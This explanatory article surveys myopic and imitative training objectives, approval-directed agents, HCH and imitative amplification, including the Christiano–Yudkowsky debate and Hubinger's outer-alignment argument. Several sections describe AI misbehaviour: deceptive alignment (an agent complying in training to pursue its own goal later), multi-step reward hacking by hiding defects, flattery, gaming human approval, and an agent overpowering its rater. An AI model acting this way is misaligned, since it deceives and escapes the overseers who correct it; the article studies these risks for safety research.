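# Myopic and imitative training objectives for planning agents, including imitative amplification

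## Training signals for agents that plan

Myopic and imitative training objectives are alternatives to reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an AI system for long tasks. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a scoring rule gives points for the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to collect more points. Under a myopic (short-sighted) objective, training credits an action only with the score that arrives at once or soon after. Under an imitative objective, the score is based on how closely the system matches what a human would have done in the same situation. AI safety researchers have worked on both since 2014, mostly because they worry that a system that optimises long-run results can find a plan that scores well but that nobody wanted. Past some level of ability, the people doing the scoring may not notice such a plan.

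The worry is about planning agents, which choose actions based on their expected later consequences. Some engineers build the planning in by hand. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a learned model of its environment (a "world model"). Its search algorithm tries sequences of moves in that model and picks the move with the best predicted long-run result. A developer can set the depth of such a search.

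Other networks learn to plan during training, without any search code. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Linear classifiers given only the network's internal activations could predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Classifiers given only the board did far worse. When the researchers edited those activations, the agent formed and carried out different plans. The evidence on language models is less settled. Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed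 the hidden states of models during step-by-step reasoning and found that precise planning reaches only a short way ahead. None of these networks has a depth setting that developers can turn down, but developers do control the training signal.

### Return and discount

The standard vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, and specifically from its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action; one step later it receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An episode is one run with a natural end, such as a game of chess, after which the environment resets. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the discounted return:

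$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count now.

Suppose an assistant runs a month-long bathroom renovation, taking one step per day. On the first day it can order the tiles and earn a reward of 1 for visible progress, or re-measure the walls and earn 0. Re-measuring prevents a wrong order and so earns a reward of 10 twenty days later. With γ = 0.9, that later reward has a present value of 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, so re-measuring is slightly better. With γ = 0, the return is just the next reward, so the assistant orders the tiles.

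*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same contrast as two objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the policy that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. Myopic optimisation drops the second term. This shortens the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of future reward that training credits to an action, from the whole episode to a single step. This loses nothing if actions don't affect later rewards, as Sutton and Barto point out, but in most tasks worth automating they do. To complete a month of building work, a zero-discount assistant therefore needs a source of foresight other than the return.

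### One renovation under three signals

Suppose first that the homeowner rewards the outcome. On day 30 she considers the bathroom, the bill and the time taken, and gives a mark out of ten. Training credits every action of the month with that mark, which pushes the assistant towards whatever raises it. Say that on day 12 the tiler finds damp behind the shower wall. A plumber would charge £900 and take four days, while tiling over the damp is free and will not show by day 30. Training on the mark therefore favours tiling over the damp. It also favours earlier actions that make this easier. If the assistant hires a tiler on day 3 who never mentions damp, work will continue without delay on day 12, and nothing about the hiring looks wrong on day 3. Farquhar and colleagues call this pattern multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return only through a combination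 of at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

She could rate each step instead. Every morning the assistant proposes its next action, she scores the proposal before anything happens, and training credits the action with only that score. She can take distant effects into account, and may score the re-measuring higher because she expects it to save trouble. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of forecast non-myopic approval. But the day-3 hiring gains no credit from a quiet day 12. Training now favours proposals that look good to her when she reads them. If the assistant can get a better score by leaving the damp out of its proposal, training will favour leaving it out. This is reward hacking in a single step, which a short horizon does not prevent.

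An imitative signal requires records of what an expert, such as an experienced project manager, did in each situation across many renovations. Training raises the probability that the assistant's policy assigns to the same actions, regardless of the final bill. If the manager covered up damp one time in twenty, a perfect imitator would too. It learns his foresight along with his errors, and nothing in the signal rewards doing better than he did. Imitative amplification tries to improve the behaviour being imitated by letting the human consult many copies of the model before acting. Its idealised limit is a tree of humans consulting one another, known as HCH.

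Myopia and imitation are different properties, though writers often mention them together. The project manager re-measured because he was thinking about tiles three weeks away, so someone who copies him copies far-sighted behaviour. An assistant with γ = 0 whose reward is how pleased the homeowner sounds each evening is perfectly myopic, but it will learn to flatter her because that immediate reward is bad. The two properties can also coincide, as in the zero-discount imitator that Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger discuss in *Open Problems in Myopia* (2021). Such an agent never imitates badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier, but Xu and Hubinger add the large caveat that any imperfection in the imitation would be unsafe.

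Each of these signals is a stand-in for what the homeowner wants, so Goodhart's law applies: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them while losing the game. They advise rewarding only the win and leaving the method to the agent.

Taken at face value, that advice counts against rating steps at all. It works for chess because the rules define winning. Farquhar and colleagues note that settings such as dialogue or computer use are too open-ended for anyone to specify a reward that matches the intention, and a renovation is surely closer to those than to chess. If there is damp behind the wall, the day-30 mark is more like a count of captured pieces than like checkmate.

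### Outer, inner and deceptive alignment

A network trained on a good objective may still not pursue it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal, from inner alignment, which concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained model itself pursues, if it has one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, tested for outer alignment by asking whether we would like a model that was actually trying to optimise the training objective.

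An inner failure can occur even when the reward is correct. In the 2019 paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. When the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to the red objects.

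Usage has since widened. In the discussion *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, outer alignment covers the loss function and the training environment, while inner alignment covers the architecture, the optimisation procedure and the inductive biases (training's tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well). Some researchers reject the split. The essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that complete inner alignment to one kind of goal is unnatural, has never been observed and is probably unnecessary. Most of the debate over myopic and imitative signals still uses the split.

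The inner alignment failure most relevant to myopia is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to pursue a different aim later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a 3×3 grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the training algorithm modifies the agent only after the first two. The agent is assumed to know all this. If it heads for B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, training leaves its objective alone and it reaches B three times, so behaving well in training is the better plan for reaching B. Hubinger and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, with training performance as the measure, deployment performance as the goal, and the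 model itself exploiting the difference.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" proposes three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment: the model has an objective that extends across parameter updates, it represents the fact that training is selecting for a particular objective, and it expects the threat of modification to eventually go away. Myopia would remove the first condition. A model whose objective ends with the current episode gains nothing by protecting itself from the next update. According to the paper, it would pursue its own aim immediately, during training, when developers have a chance of seeing it. This is a large part of the appeal of myopic agents. But setting the discount factor γ to 0 in the training algorithm does not guarantee that the model's own objective is myopic.

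### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training credits an action only with its immediate or near-term reward. A trained model has myopic cognition if it does not choose actions for their effects beyond the present step or episode. Hubinger describes a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as distance to what HCH would answer, whereas a non-myopic model chooses based on the output's consequences.

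Myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, because that goal may do just as well within the ten minutes and training never measures anything outside them. Step ratings can also lead a model to consider the future in a more ordinary way. If the homeowner's scores reflect careful forecasts about the rest of the month, an assistant that predicts her scores well will probably have to do some forecasting itself.

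Experimental evidence also suggests that a nominally myopic algorithm can directly reward long-term behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues built a test in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting always raises the reward at the current step and lowers it at the next. A learner with γ = 0 ignores future reward, so it should always defect. Simple policy-gradient learners, which make an action more probable when good reward follows it, did so. But some agents trained with γ = 0 by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, cooperated almost 90% of the time.

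Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent that cooperated yesterday starts today in a more rewarding situation, so the average reward it records for cooperating is high. He thinks a low starting estimate for defecting contributed to the effect, and the learners are very small, so the result is weak evidence about how often this happens in practice. It does show that setting γ = 0 in the code does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the "intuitive episode", which is whatever developers have chosen to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", which is the period over which training actually pressures the model to optimise. Establishing whether the two coincide requires close inspection of the training process, and preferably experiments.

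Language model training is myopic in some senses but not others. Models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which sounds like a one-step objective. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) argues that models nevertheless take later text into account, because good prediction involves it, and that the transformer architecture makes training optimise accuracy over the entire sequence. The training is myopic about consequences, because a model's outputs do not affect the text it trains on. This stops being true once developers train models on text that AI systems wrote.

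### Safety and capability

Since 2014, researchers have asked two main questions about training signals. The first is whether a signal is safe to optimise, so that a model which scores very well on it does nothing terrible. The second is whether it can produce a capable agent. Hubinger observes that safety alone is not enough, since doing nothing is also quite safe. He divides the capability question into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train this way without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

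Farquhar and colleagues accept that if an agent learns only what its overseer can endorse in advance, it will miss excellent strategies as well as harmful ones that nobody understands. For example, in 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. A human rating each move would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for present systems, whose dangers they judge to be limited. Imitation also has capability problems. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that next-token prediction works poorly for long-horizon reasoning and planning, a weakness that researchers largely attribute to teacher forcing, the practice of training a model to continue correct text and never its own output.

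## 2014 to 2018: approval-directed agents and amplified human judgement

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described an "approval-directed" agent, which has no long-run goal of its own. Before acting, the agent, Arthur, estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The rule doesn't refer to what happens afterwards, so any foresight has to come from Hugh.

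The agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and the human overseer, so its decisions can be no better than those the weaker of the two could make.

Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage in an approval-directed agent than in a goal-directed one. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem from them. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Arthur probably just becomes a careless worker, and somebody soon notices. Hugh also doesn't have to evaluate the entire future of the world or settle every hard question before anyone switches Arthur on.

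Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh scales his ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is higher, so Arthur takes the detour.

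One reader objected that a thorough search over actions would find one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. Defenders of the idea replied that Hugh should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, and that single actions leave less room for such tricks than long sequences do. Another problem arises if Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters after the fact. If Arthur comes to believe that it will overpower Hugh and then enter a top rating for doing so, the expected rating of that action is high, so Arthur takes it and the belief comes true. An agent that looks only one step ahead is still exposed to this problem, because the rating is an event in the world that someone can tamper with. One suggested precaution was to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control.

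### Humans consulting HCH

If Hugh has to stay smarter than Arthur, he will need help once Arthur improves. Christiano's plan was to start with a simple agent and an ordinary human overseer, and then to strengthen both together. In January 2016 he described precisely where this might lead. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who became one of the plan's main critics, came up with the recursive acronym. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano proposed it as the best available definition of a person's enlightened judgement, and hence as a target for training.

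A finite version shows how fast the tree grows. Give each person one hour and let each ask five sub-questions, down to four levels below the top. The person at the top then commands

$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781$$

person-hours, or about twenty working weeks. The people on the bottom level, who cannot ask anyone anything, do 625 of those hours, which is 80% of the work. A fifth level would bring the total to 3,906.

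Real questions don't split so evenly, and a fixed allowance would waste effort on the easy ones. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the person asking a sub-question decides how much of her budget it may use, and only the amount used comes off her total. Ought is a non-profit that set out to test with real people whether this kind of delegation works.

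Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, work through the question of which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A model trained to copy people's snap judgements would inherit their errors, and a model trained on results would wait ten years for each data point. So the person at the top delegates. Part of the tree looks like this:

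- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes or groups of passengers would each design serve badly?
  - How many people would use it?
    - How many use transit now, and what is the trend?
    - What could each design carry at the bottlenecks?
- Which design costs less in total?
  - What would construction cost?
    - Which past projects are comparable?
    - How does this one differ from them?
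  - How should distant costs count against immediate ones?
- What could go wrong with each design?

Someone working on comparable projects doesn't need to know anything about passengers. The person at the top decides how much cost a given benefit justifies and which risks are acceptable, but never estimates a construction cost. These decisions are value judgements with no external standard to check them against. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a model trained on the whole process would learn the values as well as the competence.

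If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and no one answers anything. It ends only if he answers what he can and reduces the rest to smaller questions. When a question can lead back to itself, the definition does not determine a single answer. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that persuades any human who sees it to return the same answer, which would satisfy the definition. Defenders conceded that someone would have to rule out such solutions, and that no one should rely on a training method to avoid them by chance.

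Estimates of how much such a tree could achieve are guesses. One defender thought that ten levels of people, each with a day and ten sub-questions, might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. That tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. The sceptic replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Extra people help only if somebody can divide the subject into pieces that each make sense to a newcomer.

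### Amplification and distillation

No one can hire 781 person-hours for every question, so Christiano proposed to approach the tree by training. Amplification makes a stronger overseer by letting a human, H, consult several copies of the current model, A. Distillation trains one fast model to reproduce what that slow team produces. In the version that uses imitation, the loop is:

```
A <- an untrained model
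repeat:
    draw a question Q
    H chooses sub-questions q1 ... q5
    copies of A answer them
    H reads the answers and writes an answer to Q     # amplification
    train A to give H's answer when shown only Q      # distillation
```

At the start A's answers are useless, so H ignores them and answers the easy questions alone. A learns to copy those answers. H can then delegate easy questions to A and answer slightly harder ones, which A learns in turn. Suppose H works for one hour per question and asks five sub-questions, and distillation is perfect. The first trained model is then equivalent to one person-hour of work, and H with five copies of it is equivalent to 6. Three more rounds of distillation and amplification raise this to 31, 156 and then 781. Four rounds of amplification in total match the tree above, although H never spends more than an hour on any question.

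Each round uses only one step of splitting, to produce training data, and training then discards the split, so the trained model does not contain the tree. A can learn a quicker method that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, since solving a problem piece by piece is often very inefficient. The drawback is that nobody can read the trained network's reasoning the way they can read the tree's written sub-questions. Amplification mainly addresses outer alignment, by supplying something better to imitate, and leaves open what the network does internally to imitate it.

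Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this loop to the training of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests promising moves, and a search of 1,600 steps uses those suggestions to find a better one. Training then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose, which makes the next search stronger. In Christiano's scheme, a human with copies of the model takes the place of the search. Unlike Go, where the rules determine the winner, the scheme has no standard for a good answer about a transit system beyond the human's own judgement.

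For the loop to produce a safe and capable model, neither distillation nor combining the copies can introduce aims that the overseer lacks. Some humans must also be able to keep improving on the model by delegating to it, however good it gets. Christiano and colleagues point out that this improvement can be small and inefficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. They compare this with human organisations, which outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of a model would not have.

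### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. OpenAI said the puzzles had direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. In each puzzle, the model receives a large body of facts, such as a list of the links in a network, and answers questions about it.

| Task | Typical question | How the decomposer splits it | Calls to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|
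| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items, repeated k times? | Find where it is after half the repeats, then apply the other half from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable, given 64 definitions that refer to each other? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
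| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from s to t in a network of 64 points? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

A short hand-written program took the place of the human, H. It received the question and the answers to its sub-questions, but never the full set of facts. To find where a shuffle sends an item after twelve repeats, it used one sub-question to find where six repeats send the item, and a second to find where six more send the result. For the smallest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends one item, it received the correct answer directly.

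Because a real H would be expensive, the researchers also trained a second network, H′, to imitate the program. They recorded every sub-question and final answer the program produced, and trained H′ on those transcripts. H′ then worked with copies of the main model to produce most of the training data. The researchers had to keep retraining H′ because the answers it received changed as the main model improved. For the copies that answered sub-questions, they used a running average of recent versions of the model, after early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

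They compared the results with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at most a modest increase in the number of training steps. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to each network. But it required much less expert labour, using between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. Only amplification would be practical if an expert had to supply the labels by hand.

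In the shortest-path task, when the decomposer is asked for the first point on a route, it sends the same question back to the model. It then compares the model's suggestion with an alternative, often a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever is closer. This branch would never end in a literal tree of humans, but it works in training because the comparison can improve on the model's current guess.

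These results show that a model can learn a hard procedure when its only teacher knows how to split questions and combine answers, and that training on a moving target need not be unstable. They do not test the more doubtful assumptions. The hand-written splits were suitable by construction, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. Later experiments studied that question with people and language models. The puzzles also gave the model nothing to manipulate and no human to mislead, so they are hardly a test of safety. Finally, the model learned by predicting the team's answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would train it to maximise a reward learned from the team. The choice between imitation and approval became a central issue in 2020.

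### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky wrote out his doubts in March 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point. They agreed on more than the tone suggests. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation of a human would escape the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. If a developer rewards a program for solving Rubik's cubes, the developer can use the reward to check that the program solves them, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would leave out such extras because the programmer would leave them out.

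He doubted that this benefit survives inexact copying. A copy that behaves just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points is probably fine, but one that merely passes for human to a human judge offers no protection against flaws that humans can't see. Errors also compound in amplification, since each generation imitates a team made of earlier imitations.

If each person in the 781-hour tree independently has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that nobody does is about 0.04%. If each person's chance is one in 10,000, it is about 92%. Most mistakes would not ruin the final answer, and a careful person can ask the same thing twice. In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified team was slightly less accurate at each level than the model had been one level below, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. But those were unintentional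 errors on questions with definite answers, and Yudkowsky was worried about a capable system making errors on purpose.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer, produced by amplification, to inspect the weaker model's reasoning and recognise when an action served a hidden purpose. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He thought that with both in place, imitations could make mistakes constantly without becoming dangerous, and amplification would have to compensate for the mistakes. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

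Yudkowsky's next objection was that faithful imitation may itself require dangerous abilities. Imitating the Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. So a machine that could reproduce a person's thinking for a day, well enough for the copies to remain sensible inside a huge and peculiar bureaucracy, would probably have to be more capable than the person. Developers would then have a very powerful system whose aims they didn't know before the safety scheme had started. If they could already trust that system to imitate faithfully, Yudkowsky asked, why not use the same method to align a powerful AI directly?

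Christiano's answer was again to start with weak, clumsy imitations that do no harmful internal optimisation, and to have each generation help check the next. This avoids starting from a superintelligence, but the whole approach then depends on the checking. Yudkowsky's dilemma still applies wherever the imitation must be close.

They also disagreed about whether a system built from good parts would itself be good. Yudkowsky borrowed John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols, so that the room as a whole converses in Chinese. If a system can understand something its parts don't, he argued, it can also have aims they don't have. He imagined a group of people who start out knowing only arithmetic and can each learn algebra in a day. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method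 for training neural networks. One day seems too short for anyone in the system to come to understand the method, and if no one does, the people are just operating a machine whose purpose none of them can judge.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so the task is to build weak agents without harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He granted that if well-meaning agents together run a search that none of them understands, the scheme has made no progress. The two men disagreed about how far people can break difficult thinking into parts that they still understand. Christiano expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He proposed that the two of them look for simple tasks on which their intuitions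 differed and test them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about efficiency. In earlier conversations Christiano had suggested, as one possibility, training a very large and varied set of imitators and discarding any that made bad predictions. Yudkowsky estimated that with a million imitators this might take 14 million samples, each a day of human thought. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per bad imitator would be enough, but he had grown pessimistic about the idea for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was out of the question and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal, whereas Yudkowsky had been willing to consider a twentyfold one.

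Yudkowsky concluded that the plan could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had one, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but replied that researchers in rival programmes faced the same ones and had only postponed dealing with them.

### Overseer bandwidth and attacks on the tree

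The standard remedy for random mistakes is to ask several copies of a person and compare their answers, but this fails when every copy makes the same mistake for the same reason. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses the word "attack" for a situation that consistently makes a person stop cooperating in good faith. For example, a clever argument might convince the person to sabotage the project, and it would convince every other copy too. Blackmail or misleading philosophy might have the same effect.

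One such input can spread through the tree. A person corrupted by an argument can repeat it in their answer, which the person above has to read, or in sub-questions to the people below. An outsider might plant the argument in the original question, or someone in a large tree might come across it by chance. Larger trees are more exposed, so enlarging a tree to make it more capable also makes it riskier.

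As a defence, Christiano proposed restricting what each person sees. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much of a problem as they can in a period of between fifteen minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a limited list, and this limit also applies to answers to sub-questions. Christiano speculated that a list of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With the smaller list, each input could be about ten words of ordinary English or a six-pixel image.

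People can still work on large objects this way if they handle them by reference. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which is too long to give to any one person. With pointers, a person can pass on "the first half of the list" without reading it. Someone further down the chain compares two elements and reports which is larger.

With so few possible inputs, a team could in principle write down the right response to each one, replace the human with this lookup table, and check every entry. Nobody can check how a person who reads whole documents would respond to every possible input.

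This gives up much of what made the plan attractive. A high-bandwidth overseer brings common sense, and can notice a typing error and answer the question the writer meant. Much human skill also depends on seeing the whole of something; a translator who sees only ten words at a time translates worse. Christiano acknowledged such losses but thought other methods could recover much of the ability. As evidence, he described a game in which two players argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports that with the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may inspect. After three rounds, he believed the honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify the image by following the same steps from the pixels up. People recognise cats very differently, and three rounds of a game are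 weak evidence that amplification could do it this way.

Supporters had liked amplification because it would learn from humans how to reason, so researchers would not have to foresee and solve every problem of reasoning themselves. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, argued that if the human is effectively a lookup table, researchers must write most of the good reasoning into the table beforehand. Dai concluded that arguments for the high-bandwidth version, such as its use of familiar human judgement, don't automatically support the low-bandwidth version, which Christiano thought more likely to be secure.

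Small inputs may not give full protection. Simple parts can together carry out any computation, so some question might still cause a tree of incorruptible members to run a harmful program that no member recognises. Christiano at first thought a scheme of short messages and pointers, which he called meta-execution, could make the tree secure, but later added that it could not do so by itself.

Distillation adds weaknesses, because the trained model can fail on inputs that the humans would have handled well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR AI, extends this concern to most alignment proposals, which use helper models to train or check a main system and so fail if the main system exploits the helpers. The paper rates the main system's ability to exploit the helpers as medium under plain imitation learning and high under imitative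 amplification. It rates the incentive to do so as low for a plain imitator and high for a system trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

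## 2020: the argument that amplified humans are a safe target to imitate

In January 2020 Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Christiano at OpenAI, argued that a model trained to imitate amplified humans has a safer objective than one trained to win their approval or to win debates in front of them. His argument was only about outer alignment, and he wrote about inner alignment at length a few months later.

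### Judging a loss by its perfect minimisers

A loss function measures how badly a model did, and training adjusts the model to reduce that measure. Whether the resulting model is safe also depends on the rest of the training set-up, so it isn't obvious that a loss function can be aligned by itself. Hubinger thought the question was worth asking because loss functions tend to stay in use longer than the other parts of the set-up. For example, a safety scheme that amounted to "train an image classifier" would have benefited from years of progress in machine learning, while one that amounted to "train a plain convolutional network" would have become obsolete when researchers added shortcut connections between layers.

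A strict standard would require the loss to measure exactly what we care about, which Hubinger considered nearly impossible to achieve. He proposed a weaker test and called it being outer aligned at optimum. Let 𝓜 be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, and let ℓ assign a real number to each of them. Then ℓ is outer aligned at optimum if, for every M in 𝓜,

$$\ell(M) = \min_{M' \in \mathcal{M}} \ell(M') \;\Longrightarrow\; M \text{ is at least trying to do what we want.}$$

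A loss function fails the test if even one model that minimises it is harmful. Hubinger included the word "trying" to allow for models that make honest mistakes, because HCH, the tree of humans consulting humans, would make many of them.

No real training run reaches the minimum loss. Hubinger thought the test still mattered because a guarantee about the minimum limits how Goodhart's law can apply as stronger models reduce the loss. He relied on an existing division of Goodhart effects into four kinds. Test scores, when used to measure learning, can illustrate them.

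| Kind | Example | If the loss is aligned at optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top scorer was partly lucky | Gone at the optimum, possible before it |
| Extremal | Scores track learning in the normal range, but the very highest go to pupils who memorised past papers | Almost entirely ruled out |
| Causal | Pupils who learn more score higher, but generous marking raises scores and teaches nobody anything | Almost entirely ruled out |
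| Adversarial | A pupil who wants only the grade cheats | Gone at the optimum, possible before it |

If training falls short of the optimum, it could produce a regressional failure, in which the model pursues something merely correlated with a low loss, like the maze agent that headed for red objects. It could also produce deceptive alignment, which would be an adversarial failure.

This is a large concession, because a model that matches its target on all but one question in a million has an average loss very close to the minimum. The definition does not restrict what the model does on the remaining question. In 2018, Yudkowsky had worried about inexact copies of this kind.

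### Two losses and their limits

Write Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with the help of a model M. Imitative amplification trains M to minimise the distance d between its own answer and the answer of that assisted human:

$$\ell_{\text{imitate}}(M) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,d\big(M(Q),\ \mathrm{Amp}(M)(Q)\big)\big]$$

For a language model, d usually depends on how probable the model considered the sentences that the human wrote. Approval-based amplification trains M to maximise the assisted human's rating, which as a loss is

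$$\ell_{\text{approve}}(M) = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,\mathrm{Amp}(M)(\text{“How good is } M(Q) \text{ as an answer to } Q\text{?”})\big]$$

In each round, training adjusts the model that answers and holds fixed the copies that the human consults.

Suppose the question is whether a transit project will go over budget. The assisted human would write that it will probably run over by 20%, because two comparable projects did. One candidate answer repeats this. A second is better because it cites a ground survey that the human overlooked. A third invents five comparable projects and is false but very convincing. The imitative loss is lowest for the copy and penalises the other two, including the better one. Under the approval loss, the human might give the copy 7 out of 10 and the survey answer 8. If the human can't check the invented projects, they might give the false answer 9, and the loss would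 then favour it.

Hubinger's main point is about where each loss leads when training succeeds perfectly, round after round. Start with an untrained model M₀. With the imitative loss,

$$M_1 = \mathrm{Amp}(M_0), \qquad M_2 = \mathrm{Amp}(M_1) = \mathrm{Amp}(\mathrm{Amp}(M_0)), \qquad \dots$$

M₂ answers as a human would if they could consult humans who consult the untrained model, M₀. Each further round adds another level of humans above M₀. A model that no longer changes satisfies M = Amp(M) and is HCH, which consists only of humans consulting humans. Reaching HCH requires unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

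With the approval loss,

$$M_{k+1}(Q) = \arg\max_a\ \mathrm{Amp}(M_k)(\text{“How good is } a \text{ as an answer to } Q\text{?”})$$

M₂ gives whatever answer gets the top rating from a human who consults M₁, and M₁ gives whatever answer gets the top rating from a human who consults M₀. In the limit, this produces a tree whose levels alternate between humans and models that search for the answers the humans below them will rate highest. This limit differs from a model that maximises the approval of HCH, because the rater's own advisers are approval maximisers too. Hubinger thought it extremely likely that the models in this tree could game human approval, since people already do this to one another all the time.

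A rater could in principle turn approval back into imitation by writing her own answer first and then scoring how close the model came. Hubinger was sceptical, because the rater would still read the model's answer before scoring it, and a sufficiently clever answer could change how she thinks about the score.

The imitative case depends on whether HCH is aligned, and Hubinger mostly asked readers to grant that it is. He reasoned that HCH is only a group of people, and that they can be told not to do foolish things such as running arbitrary computer programs by passing messages. One reader replied that human society is also a group of people, and it often does things no single intelligent person would choose to do. Hubinger was assuming a high-bandwidth tree, whose members read whole documents, because he doubted that a low-bandwidth one could do much. Christiano had considered the high-bandwidth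 tree more vulnerable to manipulative inputs, so Hubinger was taking for granted the safety of the version that worried Christiano more.
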